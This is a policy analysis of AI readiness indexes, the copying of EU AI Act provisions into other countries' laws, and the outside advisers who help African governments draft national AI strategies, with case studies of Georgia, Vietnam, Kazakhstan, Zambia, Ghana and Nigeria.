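A readiness assessment describes one country in detail, while a readiness index scores many countries. Levy Yeyati (2025) points out in *Are we ready for AI?* that the more an assessment captures local institutions and conditions, the harder it is to compare countries, while standard measures hide differences between them.

One of the most widely used rankings is the Government AI Readiness Index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. In the 2025 edition, Iida and colleagues score 195 countries on how well their governments can use AI to benefit the public. They use 69 measurable indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and then six pillars. Each pillar score summarises its indicators on a scale from 0 to 100, and the total is a weighted average of the six pillar scores.

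The weights in the table can be worked out from the published scores, and they reproduce the totals for 13 countries, from the United States to Fiji, to within 0.01 of a point. They don't fit Australia or New Zealand, but Australia's published total of 73.11 can't be right, because Australia ranks 9th, above Canada, which ranks 12th with 74.66. The last two columns show Georgia, which was still preparing its first strategy.

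| Pillar | What it covers | Weight | Georgia's score | Points towards total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | A clear national AI policy, resources for it, international cooperation | 10% | 19.00 | 1.90 |
| AI Infrastructure | Computing power, technical infrastructure, data | 25% | 49.35 | 12.34 |
| Governance | Principles and rules that protect rights and society | 15% | 74.17 | 11.13 |
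| Public Sector Adoption | Testing and using AI in government | 15% | 47.44 | 7.12 |
| Development and Diffusion | AI companies, skills, use across the economy | 25% | 27.24 | 6.81 |
| Resilience | Handling social, economic, environmental and security risks | 10% | 34.63 | 3.46 |
| **Total** | | | | **42.75** |

Georgia's total puts it 87th. Suppose its government publishes a strategy and its Policy Capacity score rises to Nigeria's 80.50, while everything else in the world stays the same. The gain is the increase in the pillar multiplied by its weight:

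0.10 × (80.50 − 19.00) = 6.15 points

Georgia would then have 48.90 points and rank 73rd, just ahead of Slovakia. A document alone might earn less, since the pillar also covers funding and cooperation with other countries. If Georgia only matched Jamaica, which has a new strategy and scores 50.00 on Policy Capacity, it would gain 3.10 points and rank 80th.

To gain the same 6.15 points from infrastructure, Georgia would have to raise its score on that pillar by 24.6 points, to 73.95. That is slightly above the score of the United Arab Emirates, which can pay for very large data centres. A ministry can write a strategy in a year with a few consultants, so writing one is the obvious first step for an official under pressure to improve the ranking.

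A strategy can raise a country's ranking only so far, because Policy Capacity contributes at most 10 points. Egypt has a perfect Policy Capacity score but ranks 52nd, while Switzerland scores only 39 and ranks 26th. The incentive to have a strategy is strongest in the middle of the table, where scores are so close that a few points can move a country many places.

Year-to-year changes in rank are less informative than they look. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt climbed 14 places, from 65th to 51st. Oxford Insights later corrected errors in the December release, which left Egypt 52nd. It had also changed what the index measures. The 2024 edition measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services, using 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars, as UCLA's *Data Critique* explains. Egypt did publish a new strategy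 in 2025, but some of the climb may come from the new method.

On risk, the whole Resilience pillar is worth 10 points, the same as Policy Capacity, and Governance is worth 15. None of the six pillars is devoted to foreign companies' control of a country's AI, though the infrastructure pillar partly covers this by considering whether computing power will be available over the long term. Oxford Insights' chief executive expects a clearer split between a few "model makers" and the many "model takers" that manage AI's effects. The index still scores both groups on one scale and gives a quarter of its points for having a mature AI sector and spreading the technology.

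### An index built on rights

The Global Index on Responsible AI is based on human rights and gives countries points for protecting people. The Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa produces it, and more than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators contributed to the 2026 edition. The index covers 135 countries with 38 indicators, many of which Adeleke and colleagues derived from the UNESCO Recommendation.

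The score has five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and AI in public services. In each dimension, government policy counts for 60%, background conditions such as the rule of law for 30%, and the work of civil society groups for 10%. The score covers 17 policy topics, including children's rights, AI literacy, misinformation and public procurement.

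For each topic, a government can earn up to 22 points before conversion to a common scale: 16 for laws and policies and six for programmes under way. A binding law gets 12 points for its type, a non-binding strategy 10 or 11, a guideline 7 and a draft 1. A strategy therefore earns nearly as much as a law on the same topic, although on most topics its points are halved if it is the only document and covers only public or only private bodies. Naming a budget in a strategy adds a quarter of a point, while each programme under way adds two points.

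These rules give governments good reason to mention every topic in their strategies, and much more reason to start programmes than to promise money for them. They could also lead governments to include a paragraph each on gender, children, the environment and language, regardless of what the drafters think is most urgent at home.

Unlike the Oxford Insights index, the Global Index subtracts points for certain ways governments themselves use AI. Researchers look for documented uses in seven categories, including biometric surveillance, social scoring and influence operations. The categories draw partly on the EU AI Act. One case cuts a country's score by 4%, and four or more cut it by 10%. Thirty-five countries received a penalty. Because the evidence has to be public, a government that suppresses journalists may avoid a penalty.

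Safety and security is one of four policy topics under trust and safety. It can contribute at most 3 points out of 100 (20% × 60% ÷ 4), the same as misinformation. Adeleke and colleagues also map their indicators to the UNESCO Recommendation, but none fall under two of its policy areas: health, and development and international cooperation. They include no separate indicator for dependence on foreign suppliers or for market concentration.

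The two rankings put different African countries first. Nigeria leads Africa in the Global Index, at 38th of 135, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress*, which credits its 2025 strategy. Oxford Insights ranks it 70th of 195, behind Egypt, South Africa, Mauritius and Kenya. In the Global Index, governments are weakest on their own use of AI in public services, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Oxford Insights gives 15% of its score to the adoption of AI in government. A country that hurriedly automates a welfare office without disclosing it could therefore raise its Oxford Insights score while lowering its Global Index score.

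Levy Yeyati compared earlier editions of these two indexes with five others. The average correlation across the seven was 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.93. The Global Index and Stanford's measure of research and industry had a correlation of −0.44, so countries that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Estonia ranked 5th on the AI Preparedness Index and 32nd on Tortoise Media's index, which emphasises investment and commercial activity.

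### What borrowing a template gets a government

A ministry with three people working on AI has good practical reasons to use a template. A questionnaire gives its staff a list of issues that would take months to compile, and a donor often pays for someone to work through it. Shehu and Onunwa found Namibia, Botswana and Zimbabwe carrying out readiness assessments, setting up task forces or outlining strategies while the discussion was still scattered across ministries. A shared list of questions at least gets those ministries to discuss the same things. Common terms also make it easier to agree on regional data standards or to learn from a neighbour's mistakes, which officials in Nairobi wanted to do more of.

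Templates can also involve citizens in AI policy. Most of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read don't encourage public consultation, but Chile's assessment included a public consultation. Once a government has voted for the UNESCO Recommendation, a journalist or rights group can ask why the police are using a system that the Recommendation advises against. No court can enforce the Recommendation, but officials can't dismiss it as a foreign idea that their country never accepted, which matters most where domestic safeguards are weak.

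Levy Yeyati argues that the rankings lead governments to "invest for the index" by publishing strategies, chasing patents and setting up showcase institutions when the money would do more good elsewhere. His best example is Saudi Arabia, whose 2024 data and AI strategy includes the goal of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. He also says that several Latin American governments published strategies, often in English, to be more visible in rankings, even though they had almost no budget to carry them out.

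He rightly calls the Latin American evidence anecdotal. A government might publish in English to attract investors. His regional averages also need care, because he gives a sample of 58 Latin American and Caribbean countries for the Oxford Insights index, but the region has 33 sovereign states. The Saudi target is better evidence because the government wrote it down. It shows that officials care about their rank, but not that they gave up a more useful policy to improve it.

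The scoring rules alone show that the incentive exists, whether or not governments have acted on it so far. Georgia will soon be a good test, because its assessment was due to finish in February 2026 and the strategy that follows could raise its Oxford Insights score by three to six points. The index has no pillar that measures whether a strategy addresses the problems found in the country's own assessment.

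## How far are AI laws copied from abroad?

A strategy usually has no legal force, so a government can copy one easily. A law is harder to copy because someone has to enforce it, and a borrowed clause may require inspectors, technical standards or courts that the country lacks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the usual candidate for the source of borrowed clauses. Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru have put parts of it into binding rules, and a related bill is before Brazil's Congress. The three countries' rules, which are already in force, leave out the EU's provisions on the most capable models.

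### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". The European market is so large that foreign companies follow EU rules to keep their customers there, without the EU having to persuade anyone. They follow the rules everywhere if running two versions of a product would cost more than running one. Lawyers call this the de facto effect. The de jure effect occurs when a foreign legislature enacts similar rules.

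*EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how the EU's AI Act could lead to similar rules in Guatemala. Guatemalan companies that sell to Europe would have to comply with the Act, and would then probably lobby for the same rules at home so that their competitors faced the same costs. This requires a country to have companies that export AI. Where most companies buy their AI from abroad, few have this reason to lobby, and officials may copy the Act just because it is a complete text that already exists.

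There is little sign of the market effect in the privacy policies of companies that offer language models, where it should be easy to see. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that these policies still use the vocabulary of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentions the AI Act, in a supplementary document. But most of the Act's duties concern testing and documentation rather than privacy, and its rules for these models had applied for only three months when the study came out.

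*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out two opposing predictions about the effect of EU AI rules in other countries. Christoph argues that the GDPR made companies rebuild their data systems, and keeping a weaker version for other countries then saved them no money. But an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and everyone else very little. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so they reach users everywhere. Both could be right, since people in Nairobi may use a model that its developer made safer for Europe while Kenyan officials never see the test results.

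### What the EU Act requires, and when

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, which rates people on their behaviour or character. High-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit, must pass a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before they are sold. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or viewing a deepfake. Most other systems face no new rules.

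A separate chapter covers general-purpose models (those that can perform many tasks), such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The Council and the Parliament added it after the European Commission's 2021 proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the Act presumes that it carries "systemic risk". Its developer must test it adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

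The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the EU changed the timetable that summer. Rules for most high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The EU delayed them partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. The first standard appeared in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gained time.

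### Three laws beside the EU text

| | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 March 2026 | January 2026 | 22 January 2026 |
| How it sorts AI systems | High, medium and low risk | Minimal, medium and high risk, and separately by autonomy | Banned uses and high-risk systems |
| Bans close to the EU's | Manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people | Manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, some biometric and emotion analysis | Manipulation, inferring sensitive data to discriminate, live biometric identification in public |
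| Local bans | Fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order | Illegal processing of personal data | Autonomous lethal capability, mass surveillance without a legal basis |
| General-purpose models | The state is to build them | No specific rules | No definition or testing duty |

**Vietnam.** The government has been open about the sources for its AI law. *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VietnamPlus, 2025), a report by the state news agency, traces the safeguards for high-risk systems to the EU and South Korea and likens the incentives for industry to Japan's. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of the concepts as taken from the EU Act, while another firm, Baker McKenzie (2026), points to many discrepancies between the two laws despite their similar terms.

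*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), the government portal's English translation, supports both descriptions. Its definition of an AI system closely follows the EU's, but the EU's follows the OECD's, so the drafters could have used either. The duties on providers of high-risk systems are better evidence of borrowing from the EU. They cover risk management, data quality, technical records, human oversight and transparency, the same topics as the EU's rules and in nearly the same order.

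Vietnam dropped the bans on social scoring and on live facial recognition by police, which would have restricted the state. It added a requirement to run important AI applications in essential sectors on national infrastructure, which addresses dependence on foreign suppliers more directly than anything in the EU Act. It also added a rule that if a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it pays compensation first and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. For example, a Hanoi hospital could have to compensate a patient and then seek repayment from a company in California.

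Vietnam's version of the EU's high-risk rules is due to apply before the EU's own. Existing systems in health, education and finance have until 1 September 2027 to comply, three months before the EU's rules for most high-risk uses begin. Other existing systems have until March 2027. In practice, much depends on decrees the government has to write and a list of high-risk systems the prime minister has to issue.

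The wording of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows evidence of copying from the EU Act. The EU Act bans certain scoring of people by their "social behaviour or known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". The unofficial English translation of Kazakhstan's law has "social behaviour or known, assumed or predicted personal characteristics". The first three bans also come in the same order as the EU's. A translator might have borrowed the EU's English, but that wouldn't explain the order. The drafters almost certainly worked from the EU text or from another document based on it.

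Kazakhstan's law differs from the EU's in effect, though. Its ban on social scoring exempts any case that national law allows, so a later law could permit the practice. It also sets a system's risk tier by what would happen if the system broke down or stopped. The EU's tiers depend mainly on what people use a system for, and a program that screens job applicants is normally high-risk. In Kazakhstan, a hiring program that runs smoothly while rejecting qualified women could land in a low tier, although another part of the law forbids discrimination.

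Kazakhstan also replaced the EU's compulsory check before sale with a voluntary one. Owners of high-risk systems need an audit only if they want the government to list their systems as trusted.

Peru's Law 31814 is a short law promoting AI, with the details set out in a 36-article regulation that the government published in September 2025. CELE, an Argentine research centre on freedom of expression, finds that the regulation broadly follows the EU's risk-based model. The Lima law firm Osterling lists a ban on autonomous lethal capability in *Nuevo marco legal para la IA en el Perú* (2025). That ban must have another source, because the EU Act excludes military AI. Compliance deadlines run from one to four years, depending on the sector or public body, according to Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

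A bill in Peru's Congress would make breaches of the country's AI law and its regulation punishable under the rules that already govern each sector. Its sponsors evidently think the present penalties are too weak or unclear.

### Brazil's bill and the rules that overtook it

Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024, and the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president postponed the vote, saying deputies were still drafting their text and needed an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The vote was then delayed until after the October elections. In early November the bill was still in the Chamber (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*).

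Brazil's bill would make AI developers pay copyright holders. The EU AI Act doesn't require payment, only that developers of general-purpose models respect copyright law, including authors' right to opt out of having their work used for training. Kazakhstan also chose an opt-out, letting developers train on a work unless its author has forbidden this in machine-readable form. Brazil's payment clause is a substantial local addition that would send money from mostly foreign developers to Brazilian writers and publishers.

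While Congress waited, other Brazilian institutions made binding rules. The National Council of Justice regulated how courts use AI, and the Superior Electoral Court set rules for people who distribute AI-generated campaign material. Startupi warned companies in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) that the electoral court's demands were immediate and severe, even though there was no general law. Schwab and colleagues count 18 binding Brazilian provisions that bear on general-purpose AI, none of them from the bill. Of the jurisdictions they studied, only the EU has more, with 26. Domestic worry about elections led to enforceable law sooner than the general bill did.

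### Did the rules for the most capable models travel?

Countries without frontier labs have mostly not copied their AI laws from abroad. Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 19 such countries and territories, plus the EU, as they stood at the end of July 2026. Several governments had adopted the EU's high-risk category, but none had adopted its class of general-purpose models by name. Among these jurisdictions, only the EU and South Korea attach duties to a property of the model itself, such as the computing power used to train it.

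South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, so a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside the Korean class. To be in that class, a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but their detailed findings count one in South Korea. They built their coding scheme partly from the EU Act, which favours the EU in any comparison of coverage, but this can't explain why so few other governments wrote binding duties for developers.

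The study doesn't include Vietnam or Kazakhstan, where the pattern is even clearer. General-purpose models appear in the Vietnamese law only as something for the state to fund and build. The Kazakh law defines an AI model as software for "specialized tasks", nearly the opposite of the EU's definition. Both legislatures acted more than a year after the EU published its final text, so the EU's late addition of its chapter on models can't explain the difference. More likely, the governments saw little point in regulating developers their countries don't have, or wanted to attract some.

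Kazakhstan's AI law has one category of its own that relates to loss of control. It classes a system as highly autonomous if people cannot correct or cancel its decisions. The law doesn't ban such systems and leaves the rules for them to other legislation.

### Who can enforce a rule against a foreign lab?

The EU has no frontier lab either, unless one counts Mistral, so a jurisdiction doesn't need to host a developer to regulate one. The EU has a market that developers don't want to lose and an AI Office that can demand information, test models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Schwab and colleagues found bodies for evaluating AI in eleven jurisdictions, but of these only the AI Office has the power to act on its findings.

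Vietnam has some of the same tools on a smaller scale. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a legal contact in the country, and officials can order a system suspended or recalled after a serious incident. But a threat to block a product works only if the company needs the country's customers more than they need the product. That is doubtful for a country of 20 million people like Kazakhstan, especially once its hospitals and ministries rely on the system.

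Governments have more control over the organisations that use AI. A bank that ignores the AI guidance of the United Arab Emirates' central bank risks its licence, even though the guidance isn't formally law. Japan applies its testing requirements through government purchasing. According to an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues, chatbots on commercial websites in Chile now identify themselves, although the consumer agency only recommended that companies disclose their use of AI. These methods can stop a bank from using an unreliable model, but the central bank can't use them to find out whether the developer checked if the same model helps people make biological weapons.

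### Model laws

A model law is a text that an international body drafts for many countries to adapt. The Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries, is working on model laws for AI at the request of its ministers. Islands Business' *Commonwealth creates model laws for global AI regulation* reports that it has already produced model laws for digital assets. Many members share a common-law heritage, so a clause written for one can often fit another's legal system. Officials also hope to avoid paying for the same work several times.

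A copied law was written for institutions that the copying country may not have. The EU's high-risk rules, for example, assume accredited assessment bodies and a library of technical standards, which even the EU didn't have ready in time. A good Commonwealth model law would offer options, such as a new AI regulator or extra powers for the existing data protection authority, and explain what each would cost to run. A small island state could then leave out what it can't staff. The ministry would still have to make those choices, and a government that adopted the model unchanged would just be copying from a different source. The Commonwealth also can't give a small member the market power it lacks unless members agree to enforce the rules together.

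### Lighter rules and trade pressure

The EU is the main source for the high-risk tiers and many of the bans in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru, but not for AI rules in general. Japan, Singapore and India rely chiefly on guidance and voluntary testing tools, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study have no binding provision of their own on general-purpose AI. Switzerland has hardly legislated on AI, which an expert reviewer attributed to Swiss reliance on the EU Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. If so, the Act influences Switzerland through the EU market even though Switzerland has not copied it.

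Chile's AI bill shows that a close copy of foreign rules can fail to win support. The government rewrote the bill along EU lines, and academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the text at public hearings, one expert told the researchers. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Critics cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argue that EU rules often fit poorly with other countries' social norms, economies and ability to enforce them.

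Pressure from the United States could also push governments towards lighter rules. In July 2025 the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil that covered its treatment of American digital companies. That gave Washington a way to pressure Brazil, but the Chamber's president gave domestic reasons for delaying the AI bill, so the investigation alone isn't evidence of coercion.

Trade agreements can limit AI laws without any threat. Vietnam and Peru belong to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that forbids members to demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale. The United States backed this rule before it left the pact's predecessor in 2017. Under Vietnam's AI law, companies don't have to disclose source code to meet their accountability duties, whereas the EU Act lets authorities request it in limited cases. The Vietnamese clause fits the treaty, but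 it also protects Vietnamese companies' trade secrets, so the drafters may have wanted it anyway.

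## Who helps governments draft their strategies?

Officials can copy a framework or a foreign law on their own, and many ministries also work with outsiders while they write. Technical assistance is staff, consultants or money that an outside body gives a government to help it write or carry out policy. A development agency might pay a consultant to interview experts and prepare a draft, or a think tank might lend the ministry some of its employees. The government then publishes the strategy under its own name, usually without saying who wrote which part.

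### How technical assistance works

How much a helper influences a strategy depends on who asked for the help, who pays for it, who writes the text and who can make the final changes.

The ministry usually makes the formal request for help, but the idea can come from the adviser. The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) is a London-based non-profit that advises governments. Its work abroad has often followed a meeting between Blair, the former British prime minister, and a country's leaders, according to Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair’s Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*.

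Governments often don't pay for the help they get. The European Commission funded the consultancy that carried out Georgia's readiness assessment, and it supports the assessment that UNESCO is running in Ghana. A consultant in that position serves both the ministry that will use the work and the donor that may award the next contract.

Authorship of the text is the hardest thing to establish. Strategies typically say that a ministry "led" the work with "support" from partners, and support can mean paying for a conference room or writing half the chapters. Approval is much better documented, because a minister or cabinet has to adopt the strategy. But a minister who can strike out a paragraph she dislikes may never learn of an option that the drafters left out.

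Governments also differ widely in how much they disclose about who helped them. In the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), the African Union Commission thanks UNESCO for technical support and names the UNESCO staff who contributed. Zambia's official entry in the OECD's policy database, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026), mentions international partners but names none of them.

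### Zambia's strategy from first draft to expiry

Zambia's Ministry of Technology and Science led the work on Zambia's AI strategy. The Global Center on AI Governance credits the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) with technical assistance and lists contributions from the Finnish government and Open Spaces, a project of USAID, the American aid agency that the US government closed in 2025. The center doesn't say what the help cost or who paid for it.

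The order of events is a little confusing. In May 2024 the minister, Felix Mutati, announced at a trade event in Kitwe that the strategy was complete (Emerging Brand Africa). His acting director for science and technology said talks with stakeholders would begin soon (ITWeb Africa, *Zambia confirms completion of AI strategy*). In early July, however, Mutati said the government was working with TBI to formulate the strategy (Ranjan, 2024, *Zambia Embarks on AI Initiative, Collaborates with Global Partners for Strategic Framework*). Within days he had also named Finland as a partner and set the launch for 24 October, the sixtieth anniversary of independence (Mulenga, 2024).

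The ministry most likely had a full draft in May and then reworked it with TBI and Finland, although TBI may have helped with the May draft too. Either way, officials had a complete text before they began the stakeholder talks, which probably limited how much those talks could change it.

The government launched the strategy in November, about four weeks late. *Zambia Unveils AI Strategy to Accelerate Digital Transformation and Economic Growth* (Ranjan, 2024) reports that Mutati praised Zambian experts for their "immense input" and said that Finland, TBI and others had helped bring the content up to "acceptable standards". This suggests that Zambians supplied the substance and outsiders improved it, but a minister has good reason to describe the work that way, and Mutati didn't say whose standards the text had to meet.

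Zambia's strategy has six pillars: regulation, skills, infrastructure and data, research, use of AI in industry, and international partnerships. CIPIT's *Zambia’s National AI Strategy*, an analysis from a research centre at Kenya's Strathmore University, describes plans for a National AI Council and a centre of excellence for emerging technologies. The government also commits to the African Union's strategy, the UNESCO Recommendation and the OECD Principles. Most national strategies contain similar items, so these don't indicate who helped Zambia draft its own.

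The timetable is slightly more distinctive, with separate goals for the first 100 days, the first year and the second year. TBI specialises in helping governments deliver on their plans, and political advisers are fond of 100-day plans, so this part may be TBI's work. But such plans are common enough that a Zambian official could have suggested one.

The Global Center considers the goals too ambitious for such a short period, because Zambia still lacks reliable power and internet connections. *Decoding Zambia’s National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens* (Nyakundi and Chetty, 2025) finds that the ministry consulted many groups but did not meaningfully include marginalised ones.

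Some of the helpers stayed involved after the launch. Finland, which gave the ministry technical support and guidance on the strategy, is now working with it on AI pilots in 20 health facilities, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia strengthens Finland innovation ties*. In February 2026 Mutati and a Finnish minister discussed a possible agreement with Nokia, the Finnish telecoms company, which had already trained 100 Zambian entrepreneurs, according to TechAfrica News' *Zambia and Finland Strengthen Collaboration on Technology, Innovation, and Digital Transformation* (2026). There is no sign that the strategy favours Finnish suppliers, and the health pilots may be an excellent use of aid. But Finland has an interest in Nokia's sales, so Zambian officials will need to look elsewhere for disinterested advice on whether to buy from the company.

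TBI also has a country director in Lusaka. UNDP (2025) announced an agreement with TBI to strengthen their joint support for the Zambian government in areas including digital inclusion, health systems and farming.

Zambia's AI strategy expires at the end of 2026, and UNESCO may have more influence on the next one. It chose Zambia as a pilot country for its revised readiness assessment. At a consultation in June, a senior ministry official said the results would shape the next phase of AI policy, according to Lusaka Times' *RAM 2.0 consultation to guide ethical, inclusive AI for economic growth* (2026). UNESCO's regional head for the social sciences warned at the same event that having a strategy does not mean institutions are ready.

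### The same helpers in several countries

GIZ, the German agency that worked on Ghana's 2023 strategy, runs FAIR Forward, a programme that supports AI policymaking in Africa and Asia. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reports that a GIZ adviser listed Rwanda's policy and Kenya's strategy among its projects. The Future Society, which also helped Ghana, took part in Rwanda's policy too, according to University College Dublin. If the Ghanaian and Rwandan documents share unusual passages, the involvement of these two organisations is the first explanation to check.

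UNESCO's role depends on when its assessment takes place. In Kenya the assessment came first, and the drafters used it as part of their baseline. Ghana's government was still carrying out the assessment when it finished its strategy, so the results can mostly affect how the strategy is implemented. UNDP appears more often as a partner in implementing policy than as a drafter.

The two versions of Ghana's AI strategy credit different sets of helpers. The 2023 version, summarised in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Ghana National AI Strategy*, credits GIZ and Smart Africa for their support and The Future Society for facilitating the work. The government reviewed that text and launched a new one, the *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), in April 2026. Its executive summary still credits GIZ and adds Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office and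 several Ghanaian helpers, including the data protection regulator, a university AI lab and MinoHealth AI Labs, a local company. Smart Africa and The Future Society are no longer in the list of supporters.

The new summary no longer credits The Future Society, but it keeps much of the old summary, including whole sentences about the strategy's purpose and the consultations behind it. The list of abbreviations still includes "TFS", for The Future Society. The new strategy therefore contains text from a project that the organisation facilitated, although ministry staff may have written those sentences themselves in 2023.

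The plan for a Responsible AI Authority is probably another leftover. The drafters modelled it partly on Britain's Office for AI, which the British government had absorbed into a larger ministry by early 2024.

Other passages are clearly new. The mission statement now mentions AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and the government wants a private Ghanaian AGI lab that competes globally. That idea is unlikely to have come from a German aid programme. The strategy also calls for GhanaChat, a language model for civil servants, partly to stop them from sending confidential information to foreign AI systems. The drafters had foreign help, but they evidently still saw dependence on foreign AI as a security problem.

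The helpers also don't seem to have caught what looks like a technical mistake. The strategy sets a target for national computing capacity of 10²¹ operations per second by 2027, rising by half an order of magnitude a year to 10²⁵ by 2035. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the targets work out as:

10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁶, or about a million chips by 2027

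10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰, or about ten billion chips by 2035

The drafters may have confused operations per second with the total operations used to train a model, which is the measure the EU uses for its 10²⁵ threshold.

Press reports on the launch of Ghana's AI strategy can overstate how many organisations helped draft it. iAfrica includes UNDP and UNESCO among the organisations that supported the drafting, but the ministry's own announcement, *Ghana launches National AI Strategy to drive digital transformation and economic growth* (2026), describes them as partners for implementation.

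**Nigeria.** The Nigerian government relied much more on people it already knew at home. In the August 2024 draft of its *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy particularly thanks Lagos Business School, the non-profit Data Science Nigeria and three state bodies. The business school's dean presented the strategy's vision when the government launched the strategy in April 2025 (Ozibo, 2025, *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*).

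The final version of Nigeria's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from the national AI centre, NCAIR, has an unusually full list of contributors. It contains 151 names, at least one of them listed twice. Twenty-two, or about 15%, work for five technology companies: seven for Huawei, five each for Meta and Microsoft, three for Amazon and two for Google. Another four are from UNESCO and two from UNDP. Most of the rest come from Nigerian organisations or from universities at home and abroad.

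The list appears under the heading of stakeholder consultation and doesn't include what anyone contributed. A Huawei employee may have written three pages on data centres or attended one workshop. Huawei would benefit from a strategy that favours building data centres, but so would many Nigerian start-ups that need computing power.

One contributor, Fola Adeleke, works for the Global Center on AI Governance and is a lead author of its Global Index, which ranks Nigeria first in Africa. This overlap is not evidence of favouritism, since the index has many other contributors and public scoring rules, but it does show how few people both advise on African AI strategies and assess them.

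The table covers thirteen African countries, whose strategies Iluobe and Selvan have also rated on safety. "Unknown" means that it is unclear who helped the government, or whether anyone did.

| Country | Outside helpers | Basis for the names |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Staff of Huawei, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, UNESCO and UNDP, among others | The strategy's list of contributors, which doesn't give their roles |
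| Ethiopia | TBI, on a 2020 draft; unknown for the policy adopted in 2024 | Journalists who saw the draft |
| Ghana | GIZ and Britain's FCDO; Smart Africa and The Future Society on the 2023 version | The two versions' summaries |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Unknown | – |
| Senegal | Unknown | – |
| South Africa | Unknown | – |
| Kenya | GIZ; UNESCO, through its readiness assessment | A GIZ adviser; the Global Center |
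| Rwanda | GIZ and The Future Society | UCD; a GIZ adviser |
| Egypt | UNESCO, through a readiness assessment that the EU helped fund; other helpers unknown | The announcement of the assessment |
| Zambia | TBI, Finland and USAID's Open Spaces | The Global Center; the minister's statements on TBI and Finland |
| Benin | Unknown | – |
| Morocco | Unknown | – |
| Mauritania | Unknown | – |

### Consultancies

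A consultancy can influence a strategy without a contract, because officials read what consultancies publish. Nigeria's strategy cites PwC, KPMG and McKinsey. Boston Consulting Group offers a complete template, the ASPIRE framework, which it says it developed while supporting national governments. ASPIRE stands for ambition, skills, policy and regulation, investment, research and innovation, and ecosystem.

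Under "ambition", a government first decides which of three types of country it is. BCG bases these types on a review of about 50 strategies. A "national enabler", such as the Nordic countries, uses AI to improve its own economy and public services. A "specialist" sells a particular expertise abroad, as France does with research. An "industry leader" competes across the whole field, as the United States and China do. The government then picks priority sectors, often five to seven, based on AI's record in each sector worldwide, the country's priorities and the sector's readiness.

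Zambia has six priority sectors and Ghana has seven. Both numbers fit BCG's advice, but BCG based its framework partly on existing strategies, so governments may have followed BCG, or BCG may have described what they were already doing. BCG, which sells AI strategy services, says that every nation needs a robust AI strategy. But it also says that Switzerland deals with AI research within other national strategies, which is a counterexample to that claim.

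BCG also worked with JICA, Japan's government aid agency, on the *Playbook for National AI Strategy and Implementation* (2026), a guide for developing countries. The playbook draws on JICA's work in Indonesia, Vietnam, Egypt and India, and presents parts of those countries' programmes as examples for others. Its five pillars are policy and partnerships, competitiveness, skills and finance, infrastructure, and safety and governance.

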